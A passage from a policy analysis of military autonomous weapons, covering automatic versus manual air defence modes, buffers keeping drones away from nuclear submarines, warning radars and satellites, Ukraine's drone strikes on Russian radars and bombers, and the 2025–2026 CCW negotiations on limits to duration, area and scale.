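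Manual mode is clearly better in the peacetime example and automatic mode in the wartime one, but the choice is harder in a crisis. If everything else keeps its peacetime value, automatic mode becomes the better choice once the chance of an attack that day passes about 1 in 180. Intelligence is rarely good enough to tell a 1 in 100 chance, which would justify automatic mode, from a 1 in 1,000 chance, which would not. A sunk ship could also start a war, which would raise *V* and favour automatic mode.

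The number of harmless tracks also matters. In 2003, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties while Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles, or more than 4,000 sorties for each missile. The Defense Science Board concluded that Patriot's largely automatic procedures would work for a heavy missile attack but were poorly suited to such crowded skies.

### Possible restrictions

An Army briefing recommended operating Patriot manually after the 2003 friendly-fire shootdowns, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). The Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley says this took Patriot "out of the fight", because ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to request permission. Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop, so the restriction's effect on missile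 defence was never tested.

Militaries could limit automatic fire to short range. The Patriot crew hit the Tornado from 25 kilometres away, according to FlightGlobal. A 10-kilometre limit would have prevented that shot if the battery had been firing automatically. It would still leave 33 seconds to stop a missile flying at 300 metres per second, and 12 seconds at 850. An airliner at cruising height never comes within range of a close-in gun. However, a short limit offers little protection to jets landing on a carrier, because they may fly close to its escorts.

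Automatic fire could be limited to tracks that look like missiles. Speed alone is a poor test, since a slow anti-ship missile flies only a little faster than an airliner. Height is a better one, because airliners do not cruise 5 metres above the sea, as some anti-ship missiles do. If such a filter prevented 99 per cent of the wrongful shots in the peacetime example, the expected loss would fall from 0.5 lives to 0.005, and automatic mode would be worthwhile even in peacetime. But a filter that excludes 99 per cent of tracks may prevent a smaller share of the errors, because some wrongly targeted tracks look like missiles. The Tornado met every criterion for a missile, and the false track over Iraq looked like one too. A strict height limit would also prevent automatic fire at missiles that dive from above.

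**Closed sectors for air corridors.** Commanders could block automatic fire into airliner routes and the return routes of friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board recommended safe return corridors, and the British inquiry found that the Tornado might have taken a different route if planners had considered where the Patriot batteries were. Corridors move part of the decision to a calmer time, which CNA found more successful than relying on the person who fires. An enemy who learned where the corridors were could send missiles along them, so crews would still need to be able to fire into them manually.

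None of these limits would have saved the two airliners, because human operators decided to fire at both. Closing the airspace to civilian flights would have saved the Ukrainian airliner.

A sensible combination for a crisis would keep long-range missiles under manual control and allow automatic fire only at low, fast tracks close to the ship. This resembles the air defence practice of setting weapons "free" against missiles and "tight" against aircraft. The software would also not need to judge hostile intent, since there is little doubt about the intent behind a missile skimming the waves towards a warship.

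### The first salvo

The main naval objection is that a ship in manual mode may be hit before anyone can switch it to automatic. In May 1987, an Iraqi jet fired two missiles at the American frigate *Stark* in the Persian Gulf and killed 37 sailors. Iraq was not at war with the United States and said the attack was a mistake. The ship's Phalanx gun was on standby and never fired. Even a crew that expects trouble can misjudge the timing. The Houthi attack before the *Gettysburg* incident came "earlier than expected", although the Americans had bombed Yemen only hours before.

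The best response is to leave the short-range automatic mode on throughout the crisis, so that crews don't have to switch it on during an attack. This might have given the *Stark* a chance to defend itself, and it would pose little danger to an airliner overhead. Crews would then have to approve only the longer-range shots, for which they have more time.

The reply is weaker against a large salvo. If eight missiles travelling at 850 metres per second arrive together, a gun with two seconds to fire will not stop them all, so the ship has to destroy most of them further out, where the crew would have about 21 seconds to approve every shot. By requiring that approval, a navy facing an opponent with many fast missiles would accept a real risk to its sailors to lower the risk of starting a war by mistake. It could reduce the risk to its sailors by keeping its ships further from the opponent's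 launchers or by keeping a radar aircraft overhead.

The trade-off is easier for an uncrewed vessel sailing alone, like the one at the disputed reef. An attack on it would endanger no crew, so its owner has little reason to use automatic mode before a war.

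## Keeping autonomous systems away from nuclear forces and early-warning assets

Even a drone that is unarmed or has its gun locked can cause alarm if it follows a submarine that carries nuclear missiles. A country relies on such submarines being able to survive a surprise attack and retaliate. If a rival can find them, the country may fear a disarming strike, an attack that destroys its nuclear weapons before it can use them. An attack on its missile silos, bombers, or the radars and satellites that warn of incoming missiles could raise the same fear.

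Leaders may have only minutes to judge such a threat. In January 1995, Russia mistook a research rocket launched off Norway for an American nuclear missile. The warning reached President Yeltsin within four minutes, and he ordered missile forces to prepare to launch before the military realised its mistake. *Reimagining Nuclear Arms Control* (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2021) attributes the alarm over a single rocket to Moscow's fear that an American attack might begin with one missile aimed at its command system.

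### From a drone mission to nuclear alarm

Entanglement is the mixing of nuclear and conventional forces, so that a conventional operation can affect nuclear weapons. *Reducing the Risks From Nuclear Entanglement* (Acton, Li and Zhao, 2018) describes several forms. Conventional weapons can threaten nuclear forces. Some missiles, such as China's DF-26, can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads. Radars, satellites and communication networks often support both kinds of operation, and some bases house both kinds of force.

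Suppose the United States and China are fighting a conventional war, and American underwater drones are hunting Chinese attack submarines, which carry no nuclear weapons. The hunt leads to nuclear alarm if five things happen:

1. The drones come close to a Chinese missile submarine, by chance or because their software confuses the two types.
2. China detects the drones.
3. Chinese officers cannot tell which type of submarine the drones are hunting.
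4. China's leaders conclude that their nuclear force is in danger and protect it, for example by dispersing mobile missiles.
5. American leaders mistake the dispersal for preparation to use nuclear weapons.

The third step is the most likely, since Acton and colleagues think an adversary may be unable to tell the two kinds of hunt apart. The fourth is less certain. China has pledged not to use nuclear weapons first, and most Chinese analysts trust that pledge, but China could keep it and still move its missiles. The fifth depends partly on whether American leaders know that their own drones might have caused the dispersal. Acton (2019), in *For Better or for Worse*, suggests putting a senior official in charge of making the military aware of such risks.

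China or Russia might also attack American warning satellites to help conventional missiles get past American defences, and Washington might mistakenly think a nuclear attack was coming.

Crewed submarines could cause the same alarm, but drones add to the risk because a navy may use them more aggressively when no crew is in danger, and because they are hard to recall when water blocks most radio signals. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz doubts that drones could track missile submarines reliably, since small vehicles have little power and must stay quiet to avoid detection. Baker (2024), in *Unmanned Vessels Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based Deterrent*, expects drones to make the oceans much more transparent. Horowitz gives good reasons to think that a disarming strike would fail, but a government could become alarmed long before its rival could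 carry one out.

### Three different limits

Discussions of AI and nuclear weapons often run together three limits that forbid different things.

| Limit | Example of what it forbids | Example of what it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Human control over nuclear launch | Software that launches missiles when it detects an attack | A nuclear-armed drone that fires only on a person's order |
| No nuclear weapons on uncrewed platforms | A nuclear-armed drone bomber, even under remote control | An unarmed drone that trails a missile submarine |
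| No autonomous systems near another state's nuclear assets | An autonomous drone that trails a missile submarine | A nuclear-armed drone in its owner's waters |

Governments have made the most progress on keeping humans in control of the use of nuclear weapons. In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control it. Britain, France and the United States had made a similar commitment in 2022. Horowitz lists these three countries and China, but not Russia, as states that have promised to keep AI out of key nuclear decisions.

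The Soviet Union's Perimeter was the closest thing to an automatic launch system. It would have passed launch authority to junior officers if it detected an attack and the leadership did not respond. Kahn (2022), in *Mending the "Broken Arrow"*, stresses that those officers would still have made the final decision. CNAS gives the best argument for automating that decision too, which is that a government certain of retaliation has less reason to launch on an ambiguous warning. But a fully automatic system could also launch on a false alarm.

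None of these promises is part of a treaty, and other nuclear diplomacy is going badly. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) nevertheless suggests that agreements on AI and nuclear weapons may be easier to reach than other nuclear ones. Later in 2026, the 75 countries that have committed to abolishing nuclear weapons urged the nuclear powers to keep theirs under human control, according to Daily Sitka Sentinel's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026). Their appeal puts some pressure on the nuclear powers but is not binding.

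States have not agreed to the second limit. The US Air Force has said that its B-21 bomber will carry nuclear weapons only with a crew aboard. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered underwater drone designed to carry a nuclear warhead across an ocean. President Putin announced a successful test in October 2025, but Horowitz notes continuing disagreement about how close the drone is to deployment.

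The wording of a ban would determine whether it covers Poseidon. CNAS suggested requiring a crew on any "recoverable" vehicle that delivers nuclear weapons, a rule that would exempt ballistic missiles. It would probably exempt Poseidon too, because Poseidon works like a very large torpedo and would not return from an attack.

No nuclear power has publicly accepted the third limit, but a proposal from September 2026 comes close to it. The News International's *US, Chinese security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for military AI* (2026) reports that the experts behind it want to build on the Biden–Xi principle, and describes the danger of an AI system interfering with a nuclear command network. Most proposals for physical distance are older and concern crewed submarines or satellites.

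### Submarine sanctuaries

A submarine sanctuary is an area where one state's missile submarines can patrol without rivals hunting them. Regehr (2018), in *Nuclear Submarines in the Arctic*, traces the idea to the Cold War. In 1983, the Canadian analyst Ron Purver discussed proposals for sanctuaries in the Barents Sea, the Sea of Okhotsk and the Gulf of Alaska. The Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev proposed in 1987 limiting anti-submarine patrols in northern waters. In 2009, the physicists Anatoli Diakov and Frank von Hippel suggested that American attack submarines stay out of Russia's side of the Arctic in exchange for Russia keeping its northern missile submarines in the Arctic, away from the American coast.

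Proposals differ on what else may enter a sanctuary. *Partitioning Nuclear Oceans*, a proposal from ACDIS, an arms control programme at the University of Illinois, would let conventionally armed ships enter but bar them from trailing the missile submarines there. Monitored lines around the sanctuary would help show that nuclear-armed submarines were not crossing its boundary.

Drones would make such rules harder to write. A zone around a disputed reef could admit unarmed drones, but in a sanctuary for missile submarines even an unarmed drone is a threat because of its sensors. Some Cold War proposals instead limited each side to two or three attack submarines for every missile submarine on the other side. Planners assumed that trailing one missile submarine took five attack submarines, so this limit seemed safe. If cheap drones could do some of the trailing, a navy could respect the cap and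 still track the other side's whole force. A ban would therefore have to cover underwater drones of every size, and probably sensors on the seabed.

The United States has a serious reason to refuse. If a nuclear war seemed unavoidable, sinking missile submarines before they fired could save millions of people. A Russian Borei submarine can carry up to 96 warheads, six on each of its 16 missiles. In 2018, the US Navy said the main role of its attack submarines was to threaten an adversary's strategic assets, and Regehr quotes an official saying "the handcuffs are off now". But this policy gives a captain or government that expects to lose a submarine a reason to use its missiles early.

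Geography makes a sanctuary more plausible in some seas than in others. Russia's submarines have little need to leave nearby waters because their missiles can reach American targets from there. However, Norway also borders the Barents Sea and would be unlikely to stop patrolling its own waters. China appears to be building a protected area in the South China Sea, where several countries have competing claims. A sanctuary there could give China military control that its neighbours have spent years resisting. If the disputed reef in the earlier example lay inside the sanctuary, China might worry more about the patrol vessel's underwater microphones, which could detect Chinese submarines, than about the vessel's gun.

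### Keep-out distances around satellites

The most detailed proposal, from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, would have China, Russia and the United States keep their satellites at least 700 kilometres from one another's in two kinds of high orbit. One is the geostationary orbit, about 36,000 kilometres above the equator, where a satellite stays over the same point on Earth. The other is the Molniya orbit, which keeps a satellite high above the Northern Hemisphere for most of each circuit. Both orbits contain satellites that warn of missile launches or carry nuclear orders.

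A satellite could pass through another's zone on its way to a new position if its owner gave 24 hours' notice, stayed at least 250 kilometres away and sent only one satellite at a time. The three countries would exchange confidential lists of the satellites they wanted to protect. In January 2021, only seven geostationary satellites would have had to move.

The distance gives the owner of the satellite at the centre of the zone time to ask questions or move it. An approaching satellite using little fuel would take about a day to cross from the edge of the zone to the centre. Even if it burned as much fuel as a communications satellite normally uses in a year to hold its position, the trip could take six hours.

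This rule suits autonomous systems because other governments can measure a satellite's position, and engineers can program the distance limit into its software. Acton and MacDonald (2021), in *Nuclear Command-and-Control Satellites Should Be Off Limits*, argue that even countries at war would want to respect the zones if they did not intend to attack these satellites. They add that governments need to negotiate before a war, while agreement is still possible.

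The proposal does not cover low orbits, where satellites constantly pass each other at high speed. This gap could grow. *Modernizing space-based nuclear command, control, and communications* (Hays and Mineiro, 2024) quotes the head of the US Space Force on the advantages of spreading nuclear command across 400 satellites. Such a network would be harder to destroy, so it would need less protection from a keep-out rule, but commanders might be more willing to attack individual satellites in it. For closer encounters in any orbit, *Arms Control Tomorrow* (Bugos, 2023) recommends an agreement modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, with standards of behaviour and regular consultations.

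### No-strike lists for warning radars

Militaries already keep no-strike lists of places, such as hospitals, that their forces must not attack. A state could add its rival's nuclear warning radars to these lists and program their coordinates into its drones as forbidden areas. These radars are large buildings in known places, so listing them would reveal almost nothing. The software would need protection against false satellite navigation signals, which could lead a drone to a radar it was meant to avoid.

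Keeping autonomous systems away from missile-warning radars might sacrifice little military advantage in a conventional war for now. Acton judged in 2019 that Chinese and Russian warning radars generally could not detect existing American conventional weapons, and that of the equivalent American radars, only the one at Fylingdales in England was likely to play a significant part in defence against conventional missiles. But warning radars can also track satellites, which gives an enemy a reason to attack them, and longer-range conventional missiles would add another. Governments would therefore find it easier to agree on a list of off-limits assets before these radars became more useful in conventional war.

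A 1971 agreement offers a modest precedent. It requires Washington and Moscow to notify each other immediately of signs of interference with their missile-warning systems if the interference could create a risk of nuclear war, but it does not forbid the interference. A new agreement could add a promise not to attack missile-warning radars and a duty to report a drone that strays near one.

### Ukraine's strikes on radars and bombers

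In May 2024, Ukrainian drones damaged a nuclear early-warning radar near Armavir in southern Russia. A few days later, a drone targeted another near Orsk, well over 1,000 kilometres from Ukraine, apparently with little effect. A Ukrainian official said the radars monitored Ukrainian military activity. An American official told the Washington Post that the sites had not supported Russia's war and that Washington had raised its concerns with Kyiv.

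Ukraine has not made public how these drones found their targets. Long-range attack drones usually follow a programmed route to fixed coordinates. If these drones did the same, they were not autonomous weapon systems, because people chose their targets before launch.

On 1 June 2025, Ukraine's security service attacked several air bases deep inside Russia with drones launched from smuggled trucks. The service said it had used 117 drones and hit 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated that about 20 were hit and ten destroyed. Some of the targets were nuclear-capable bombers, but Russia had also been using such bombers to fire conventional missiles at Ukraine.

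According to the security service, people controlled the drones remotely, but some that lost their signal switched to software that flew them along a planned route to an assigned target and triggered the warhead. This is partial autonomy, but the account does not show that software chose which aircraft to attack.

Both operations looked dangerous because Russia's nuclear doctrine had, since 2020, listed attacks on critical sites that would disrupt a nuclear response as possible grounds for using nuclear weapons. After the radar strikes, a Russian deputy foreign minister warned of an asymmetric response. Russia had begun exercises with tactical nuclear weapons two days before the Armavir strike, so they were not a reaction to it. In November 2024, Russia broadened its doctrine to cover massed attacks by aircraft, missiles and drones. This change was more likely a response to Western permission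 for Ukraine to fire long-range missiles into Russia than to the radar strikes.

After the strikes on its bombers, Moscow accused Ukraine of terrorism, and President Trump said Putin had told him Russia would have to respond. Five days after the attack, Russia fired more than 400 drones and about 45 missiles at Ukraine, by Ukraine's count, and called this retaliation. There was no public sign that Russia had raised its nuclear alert level.

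These cases show that a nuclear power can lose a radar or several bombers without using nuclear weapons, but they are weak evidence that such attacks are safe. Even if each of the three attacks had carried a 10 per cent chance of nuclear use, there would have been a 73 per cent chance that none led to it. Russia may also have taken precautions that outsiders could not see.

More importantly, Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so it could not have followed the attacks with a nuclear strike. Russia still had its missile submarines, silos and most of its warning network. If American drones had hit the same radar during a war between Russia and NATO, Russian leaders would have had much better reason to fear that a nuclear strike would follow.

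The cases also show that limits on autonomy alone do not prevent deliberate attacks. If Ukraine had kept a person in control of every drone until impact, Russia would have lost the same aircraft. Such limits reduce the risk that a machine attacks a nuclear asset by mistake or continues an attack after its owner wants to stop. To prevent deliberate attacks, a no-strike list would have to bind human commanders too.

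### What a buffer reveals and whom it protects

Declaring a protected area can reveal to rivals where to look for submarines. This risk is serious for a buffer that moves with each submarine, because warning other navies away would give away its position. A large, fixed sanctuary reveals much less, since rivals already know roughly where the submarines patrol.

Even so, concentrating submarines in a known area is dangerous if a rival breaks the rule. A drone that travels at 5 knots and can detect a submarine 10 kilometres away on either side could search about 4,400 square kilometres a day. A hundred such drones could cover the 1.4 million square kilometres of the Barents Sea in a little over three days. A real search would take longer, because submarines move and a quiet one may be undetectable at that distance. A sanctuary should therefore be large, and its owner should remain free to patrol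 it and send submarines elsewhere. Mobile missile launchers also depend on staying hidden, but silos, warning radars and high-orbit satellites mostly do not.

A second objection is that buffers protect forces an enemy may lawfully attack. The law of armed conflict generally allows attacks on a bomber that is firing conventional missiles, even if it could also carry nuclear ones. Ukraine could hardly have accepted a rule that protected such bombers while they were attacking its cities. Negotiators could agree that an asset loses its protection when its owner uses it in a conventional attack. They could also limit the rule to autonomous systems, so a commander could still order an attack and take responsibility for it.

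Such exceptions would be harder to apply to a radar or communications satellite, because its owner can use it for nuclear and conventional operations at the same time, and an enemy may not know which operations it is supporting. Governments would have to decide in advance whether the military advantage of attacking one is worth the nuclear risk.

The rules could also reward a country for placing conventional forces near nuclear ones. Acton and colleagues note that some Chinese missile bases are responsible for both nuclear and conventional missiles, and that China may not want to separate them because mixing them helps deter American attacks. If a 50-kilometre buffer surrounded every base with nuclear missiles, China could protect more conventional missiles by moving them inside the buffers. The United States would gain less protection if it kept its nuclear and conventional forces apart.

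One response is to protect only assets that the owner has declared, cap their number, and remove protection from any site where the owner adds conventional forces. But this would sometimes punish countries for decisions made long ago. Peczeli and Bahney (2021) point out that countries placed nuclear and conventional systems together during the Cold War for various reasons, and Acton and colleagues expect cost to discourage Russia from separating its forces now. A rule that applied only to conventional forces added after the agreement might be more acceptable.

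Governments that cannot agree on a buffer could start by giving each other advance notice of deployments. Acton and colleagues suggest that before Russia or the United States masses ships or aircraft that carry cruise missiles within range of the other's strategic targets, it should notify the other and explain the deployment. The same rule could cover ships that carry large numbers of drones. Notice would give the other government a chance to ask about the drones before they arrived, without revealing the location of any submarine. It would not protect any base from attack.

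## Limits on duration, area and scale in the United Nations talks

Scope limits cap the target types, duration, area and number of engagements in a single use of a weapon, whereas a buffer around a radar or a submarine restricts where the weapon may go. Governments have negotiated over these caps for years in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). However, the negotiators had war in mind, and a confrontation at a disputed reef would begin in peacetime.

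### The convention and its consensus rule

Diplomats concluded the CCW in 1980. The convention contains general provisions, and separate protocols restrict particular weapons, including mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Rules on autonomous weapons could become a new protocol. According to Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026), the convention has 128 parties. They include the United States, Russia, China, Israel and Türkiye.

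The parties decide by consensus, so a proposal fails if any party formally objects. This gives the states with the most advanced weapons a reason to take part, because the others cannot outvote them. It also lets a few states weaken a text that most others support. Some governments grew frustrated with the rule and went outside the convention to negotiate bans on anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither ban.

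The parties agreed in 2013 to start discussing autonomous weapons, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, and a formal Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) first met in 2017. In 2023 the parties asked the group to agree on "a set of elements of an instrument", draft provisions that could later go into a treaty or a non-binding document. The Dutch chair led this work through a "rolling text", a draft that the chair revised as the talks went on, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

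### From the Red Cross proposal to the 2026 report

In May 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) called for new binding rules on autonomous weapons. It recommended banning unpredictable weapons and those that target people, and limiting the rest. States would restrict the types of target, for example to objects that are military by nature, and the duration, geographical scope and scale of use. They would also restrict the situations of use, for example to places with no civilians present. People would supervise the weapon and be able to switch it off.

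In 2023 the expert group at the Geneva talks agreed that states should, when necessary, limit the types of targets a weapon can engage and the duration, geographical scope and scale of its operation.

GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), in its version of 18 December, called for the people responsible for a lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS) to be able to anticipate and control its effects (third section, paragraph 7B). One way to do this was to restrict the types of targets, the duration, the geographical scope and "the number of engagements that LAWS can undertake autonomously". Under paragraph 7E, states should also keep the weapon within "a defined perimeter" and use it only against "military objects".

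The ICRC treats paragraph 7E as an earlier form of the rule it wants, although "military objects" is looser than "military objectives by nature". The difference matters because a civilian object can temporarily become a lawful target. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a bus that carries soldiers and then goes back to carrying civilians before the weapon strikes. A warship or a tank is much less likely to change status in this way.

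The chair circulated a draft final report on 7 July 2026, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA). The draft still contained the main limits; Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) lists restrictions on scale, type of target, time, space and number of engagements among the measures in paragraph 36. But it no longer included the restriction to military objectives by nature, which the ICRC asked states to restore.

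The group held its last session from 31 August to 4 September. By the second day, the chair had proposed deleting the reference to the number of engagements. The delegates adopted the report in the early hours of 5 September, but it is dated 4 September because they had "stopped the clock" the evening before, a diplomatic practice that lets a meeting run late without formally missing its deadline.

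The adopted report probably kept the caps on target types, duration, area and scale, but as recommendations. On 3 September the chair told delegates that some of them could not accept "shall" because it sounded like treaty language, according to an automatic and unofficial United Nations transcript. The chair also described one of the control measures, apparently the one on scope, as essentially in line with the 2023 report, which used "should". The next day Türkiye named several paragraphs that used "must". It did not name paragraph 36, which by then contained the control measures, but it did not present its list as complete. It is less clear whether the cap on the number of engagements returned.

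| Limit | ICRC, 2021 | December 2025 draft | July 2026 draft | Adopted report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target types | Yes, for example only objects military by nature | Yes, and only "military objects" | Yes, but not restricted to objects military by nature | Probably kept |
| Duration | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably kept |
| Area | Yes | Yes, with a defined perimeter | Yes | Probably kept |
| Number of engagements | As part of scale | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
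| Only where no civilians are present | Yes, as an example | No | No | No sign of it |

The report is not a treaty, so even "shall" would not have made the limits binding. The wording still matters because governments that want weak rules can cite it when they negotiate an instrument.

Human Rights Watch blames Russia and the United States, among others, for further late cuts, including the removal of references to ethics and to weapons being predictable and reliable. Removing the reference to predictability weakens the scope limits, because a commander can choose a sensible area and duration only by knowing how the weapon is likely to behave there. The chair later said that the report still required people to be able to understand a weapon's use and likely effects, which partly overlaps with predictability.

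The report's definition of an autonomous weapon may help with weapons whose autonomy an operator can switch on and off. According to the United Nations transcript, the chair recorded an understanding hours before the report's adoption that the definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended it for. On that reading, the armed vessel at the reef would count as an autonomous weapon even while an operator ashore controlled its gun. States may well read the definition differently once they have to apply it, and the title of EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) includes the question of whether this was consensus without agreement.

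### Where governments disagreed

On 1 September, delegates argued over the caps. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), another automatic transcript, shows that they mainly disagreed about whether the control measures should be compulsory.

The ICRC said every autonomous weapon needed all of these limits, and that states must not dilute them or present them as optional. Bangladesh, which wants a binding treaty, warned that phrases such as "can limit" could turn essential safeguards into options. Norway and Nigeria wanted to restore the deleted reference to the number of engagements, while Denmark welcomed the deletion. Norway accepted that the word "scale" already covered it, but argued that making a weapon stop for new authorisation after a set number of engagements was a practical way to keep it in line with its commander's intentions.

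Israel, Canada and Australia opposed any wording that would require limits on duration, area and scale in every case. There is a good argument for their view, since a ship's missile defence may need to run for days, and a short time limit would put the crew at greater risk while doing little to protect civilians. A torpedo that can hit only submarines may also safely search a far larger area than a drone looking for trucks near a town. But the ICRC pointed out that the draft set no maximum area or duration. A commander could therefore have complied with a compulsory rule by choosing a long period where that was safe.

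The United States said that people always need to take measures to limit civilian harm, and it objected to the word "can" in the chair's draft as too weak. However, it treated limits on duration and area only as examples of such measures, and said the law of armed conflict "does not abstractly impose time limits". It also proposed that people should be able to redirect, suspend or cancel an engagement "to the extent feasible". American policy already requires engagements to fit the time and area that a commander intends, so the United States would have to change little. The word "feasible" leaves a large exception for when an enemy is jamming a commander's communications links.

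China called the references to scale, duration and geographical scope "quite limiting" and asked to keep only the reference to types of targets because, it said, different battles call for different ways of complying with the law. In the same statement, China said that human control should be a core element of the text. Its amendment would fit poorly with that aim at sea, because a vessel that could attack only warships might still patrol for weeks across an area where several navies operate.

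Russia opposed new restrictions in general. After the report's adoption, the Russian delegate saw no "convincing arguments for the need to introduce any preventive additional restrictions or prohibitions", according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Russia accepts that people should control autonomous weapons but wants each state to choose how. It also argues that these weapons can reduce harm in war.

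Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the report created no new obligations and should not become the basis for a treaty. It added that the rule against a weapon changing its own mission does not prohibit autonomous functions that a person has authorised beforehand, "including for self-protection and navigation". Self-protection is the function most likely to make an uncrewed vessel fire in a crisis, so this reading would leave the most dangerous case at the reef to each government's discretion.

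### The November decision

In September 2025, 42 countries called the rolling text a sufficient basis for negotiations. By Human Rights Watch's count, 76 did a year later, 70 of them parties to the convention. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives a higher figure for November 2026, but it counts support for a binding instrument in general. Austria, one of the most active of these states, argued in September that another round of discussion would solve nothing and that the parties should start negotiating.

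In October, Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee at the November review conference, proposed 15 days of negotiations in 2027 and another 15 in 2028, leading to a draft protocol. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reports that seven countries had asked for a faster timetable, with a draft in 2027. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a resolution on the subject at the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough to pass a resolution.

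The review conference ended on 21 November with a compromise. The expert group will spend 2027 and 2028 drawing up an instrument, but the parties left open whether it will be legally binding. The headline of Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the lack of a treaty mandate to American and Russian opposition.

The new mandate is still a step forward, because the group's previous task was only to formulate elements. A non-binding instrument could also help with scope limits, since a navy can write a maximum duration into its orders without any ratification. But the result will require consensus, and the positions taken in September give little reason to expect specific numbers for area or time.

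### Why the limits work better together

A simple estimate shows how the caps interact. Suppose an autonomous weapon searches an area for a certain type of military target. The area also contains look-alikes, which are harmless objects that its sensors might confuse with that target. Then:

Expected wrongful engagements ≈ look-alikes per km² × area × false-match rate × (1 + duration ÷ turnover time)

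The false-match rate is the chance that the software mistakes a given look-alike for a target. The turnover time is how long new look-alikes take to replace those in the area. The "1" in the brackets represents the look-alikes present at the start, and the rest represents those that arrive later.

The figures below are illustrative and don't describe any real weapon. They are based on assumed values of 0.05 look-alikes per square kilometre, a 2 per cent false-match rate and a six-hour turnover time.

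| Area | 6 hours | 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 100 km² | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 400 km² | 0.8 | 2.0 |

For the largest mission, cutting the duration to six hours reduces the expected mistakes from 2.0 to 0.8. Cutting the area to 100 square kilometres instead reduces them to 0.5, and doing both reduces them to 0.2. A tight limit on one can make up for a loose limit on the other only up to a point. Even a very short mission over 400 square kilometres would produce 0.4 expected mistakes, because the weapon has to classify everything already in the area.

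Limits on target types reduce the other two terms, the number of look-alikes and the false-match rate. A weapon that may attack only large warships will meet fewer look-alikes than one that may attack any armed boat, and it will probably mistake a smaller share of them for its target. China's proposal to keep only the limit on target types would therefore still have had some value. If the narrower target list halved both terms, the largest mission would produce 0.5 expected mistakes.

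A cap on engagements limits the damage when the other estimates are wrong. If mistakes are independent, an average of 2.0 mistakes per mission means about an 86 per cent chance of at least one, and sometimes there will be four or five. A weapon that had to stop after one engagement could make at most one mistake, so the average would fall to about 0.86. On the smallest mission, the same cap would reduce the average only from 0.2 to 0.18. Norway's argument for naming the cap is therefore strongest for large or long missions, and for software with a flaw that makes it misidentify every fishing boat of a certain shape.

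The estimate assumes that the weapon searches the whole area, checks each look-alike once, fires at every match and never runs out of ammunition. It also assumes that nobody intervenes and that traffic is spread evenly, but fishing boats gather where the fish are. Checking each object repeatedly could produce more mistakes, or fewer if the software waited for several matches before firing.

The caps must also cover the whole operation. Ten vessels that each patrol a separate area of 100 square kilometres for six hours would together be expected to make 2.0 mistakes, the same as one vessel on the largest mission. The word "scale" in the UN drafts could include fleet size, but the drafts define it through target types, duration, area and engagements. A future instrument should also mention the number of weapons.

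### The peacetime gap

The UN drafts are based on the law of armed conflict. The December 2025 version refers to parties to a conflict, attacks, and the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants, but a tense patrol in peacetime involves no parties to a conflict.

Some governments tried to widen the text. Bangladesh mentioned the law on the use of force and human rights obligations. Pakistan said that autonomous weapons raise questions "before any attack is contemplated". But Israel wanted to mention only the law of armed conflict, to avoid importing obligations from elsewhere. The United States, supported by several countries, proposed referring to the international law that applies in armed conflict.

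Human Rights Watch says the final report covers only the law of armed conflict. The chair described the result slightly more broadly, as compliance with "international law applicable in armed conflict". Norway pointed out that this phrase could include human rights law during a war, but neither description covers a patrol before a war begins.

The narrow text is defensible. The CCW mainly regulates weapons in armed conflict, and trying to settle peacetime law as well could have broken the group's consensus. Other law still applies whether or not the report mentions it. Some of the measures, such as testing, training and legal reviews, take place in peacetime anyway.

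Peacetime law sets stricter standards but has no equivalent list of practical measures for machines. Under human rights law, officials may use force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort. The ICRC considers autonomous weapons that target people probably incompatible with this standard. Governments disagree about how far human rights treaties apply outside their own territory, which makes the treaties harder to rely on at a disputed reef.

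The law of the sea has similar standards for stopping ships. In the 1999 *Saiga* case, which concerned shots a Guinean patrol had fired at a tanker, an international tribunal held that a patrol should first signal a ship to stop and may then take other steps, such as firing across its bow. The patrol may use force against the ship only as a last resort, after a warning and with every effort to avoid endangering life. A limit on area and duration would not make a machine follow these steps.

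The formula also works differently in peacetime, when firing at a warship because of its type would be wrong even if the software had identified it correctly. Suppose there are 0.002 rival ships per square kilometre and the software recognises 95 per cent of them. A six-hour mission over 100 square kilometres would then produce 0.38 expected wrongful engagements with those ships alone, nearly twice the 0.2 from look-alikes, and better recognition would raise the 0.38 further.

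The ICRC's preferred restriction to military objectives by nature has the same weakness. It would rule out attacks on fishing boats but allow attacks on warships, which are military objectives by nature. In peacetime, those are the attacks most likely to start a war. The restriction might protect the coastguard cutter at the reef, but even that is uncertain because some coastguards, including China's, belong to the armed forces or to a paramilitary force.

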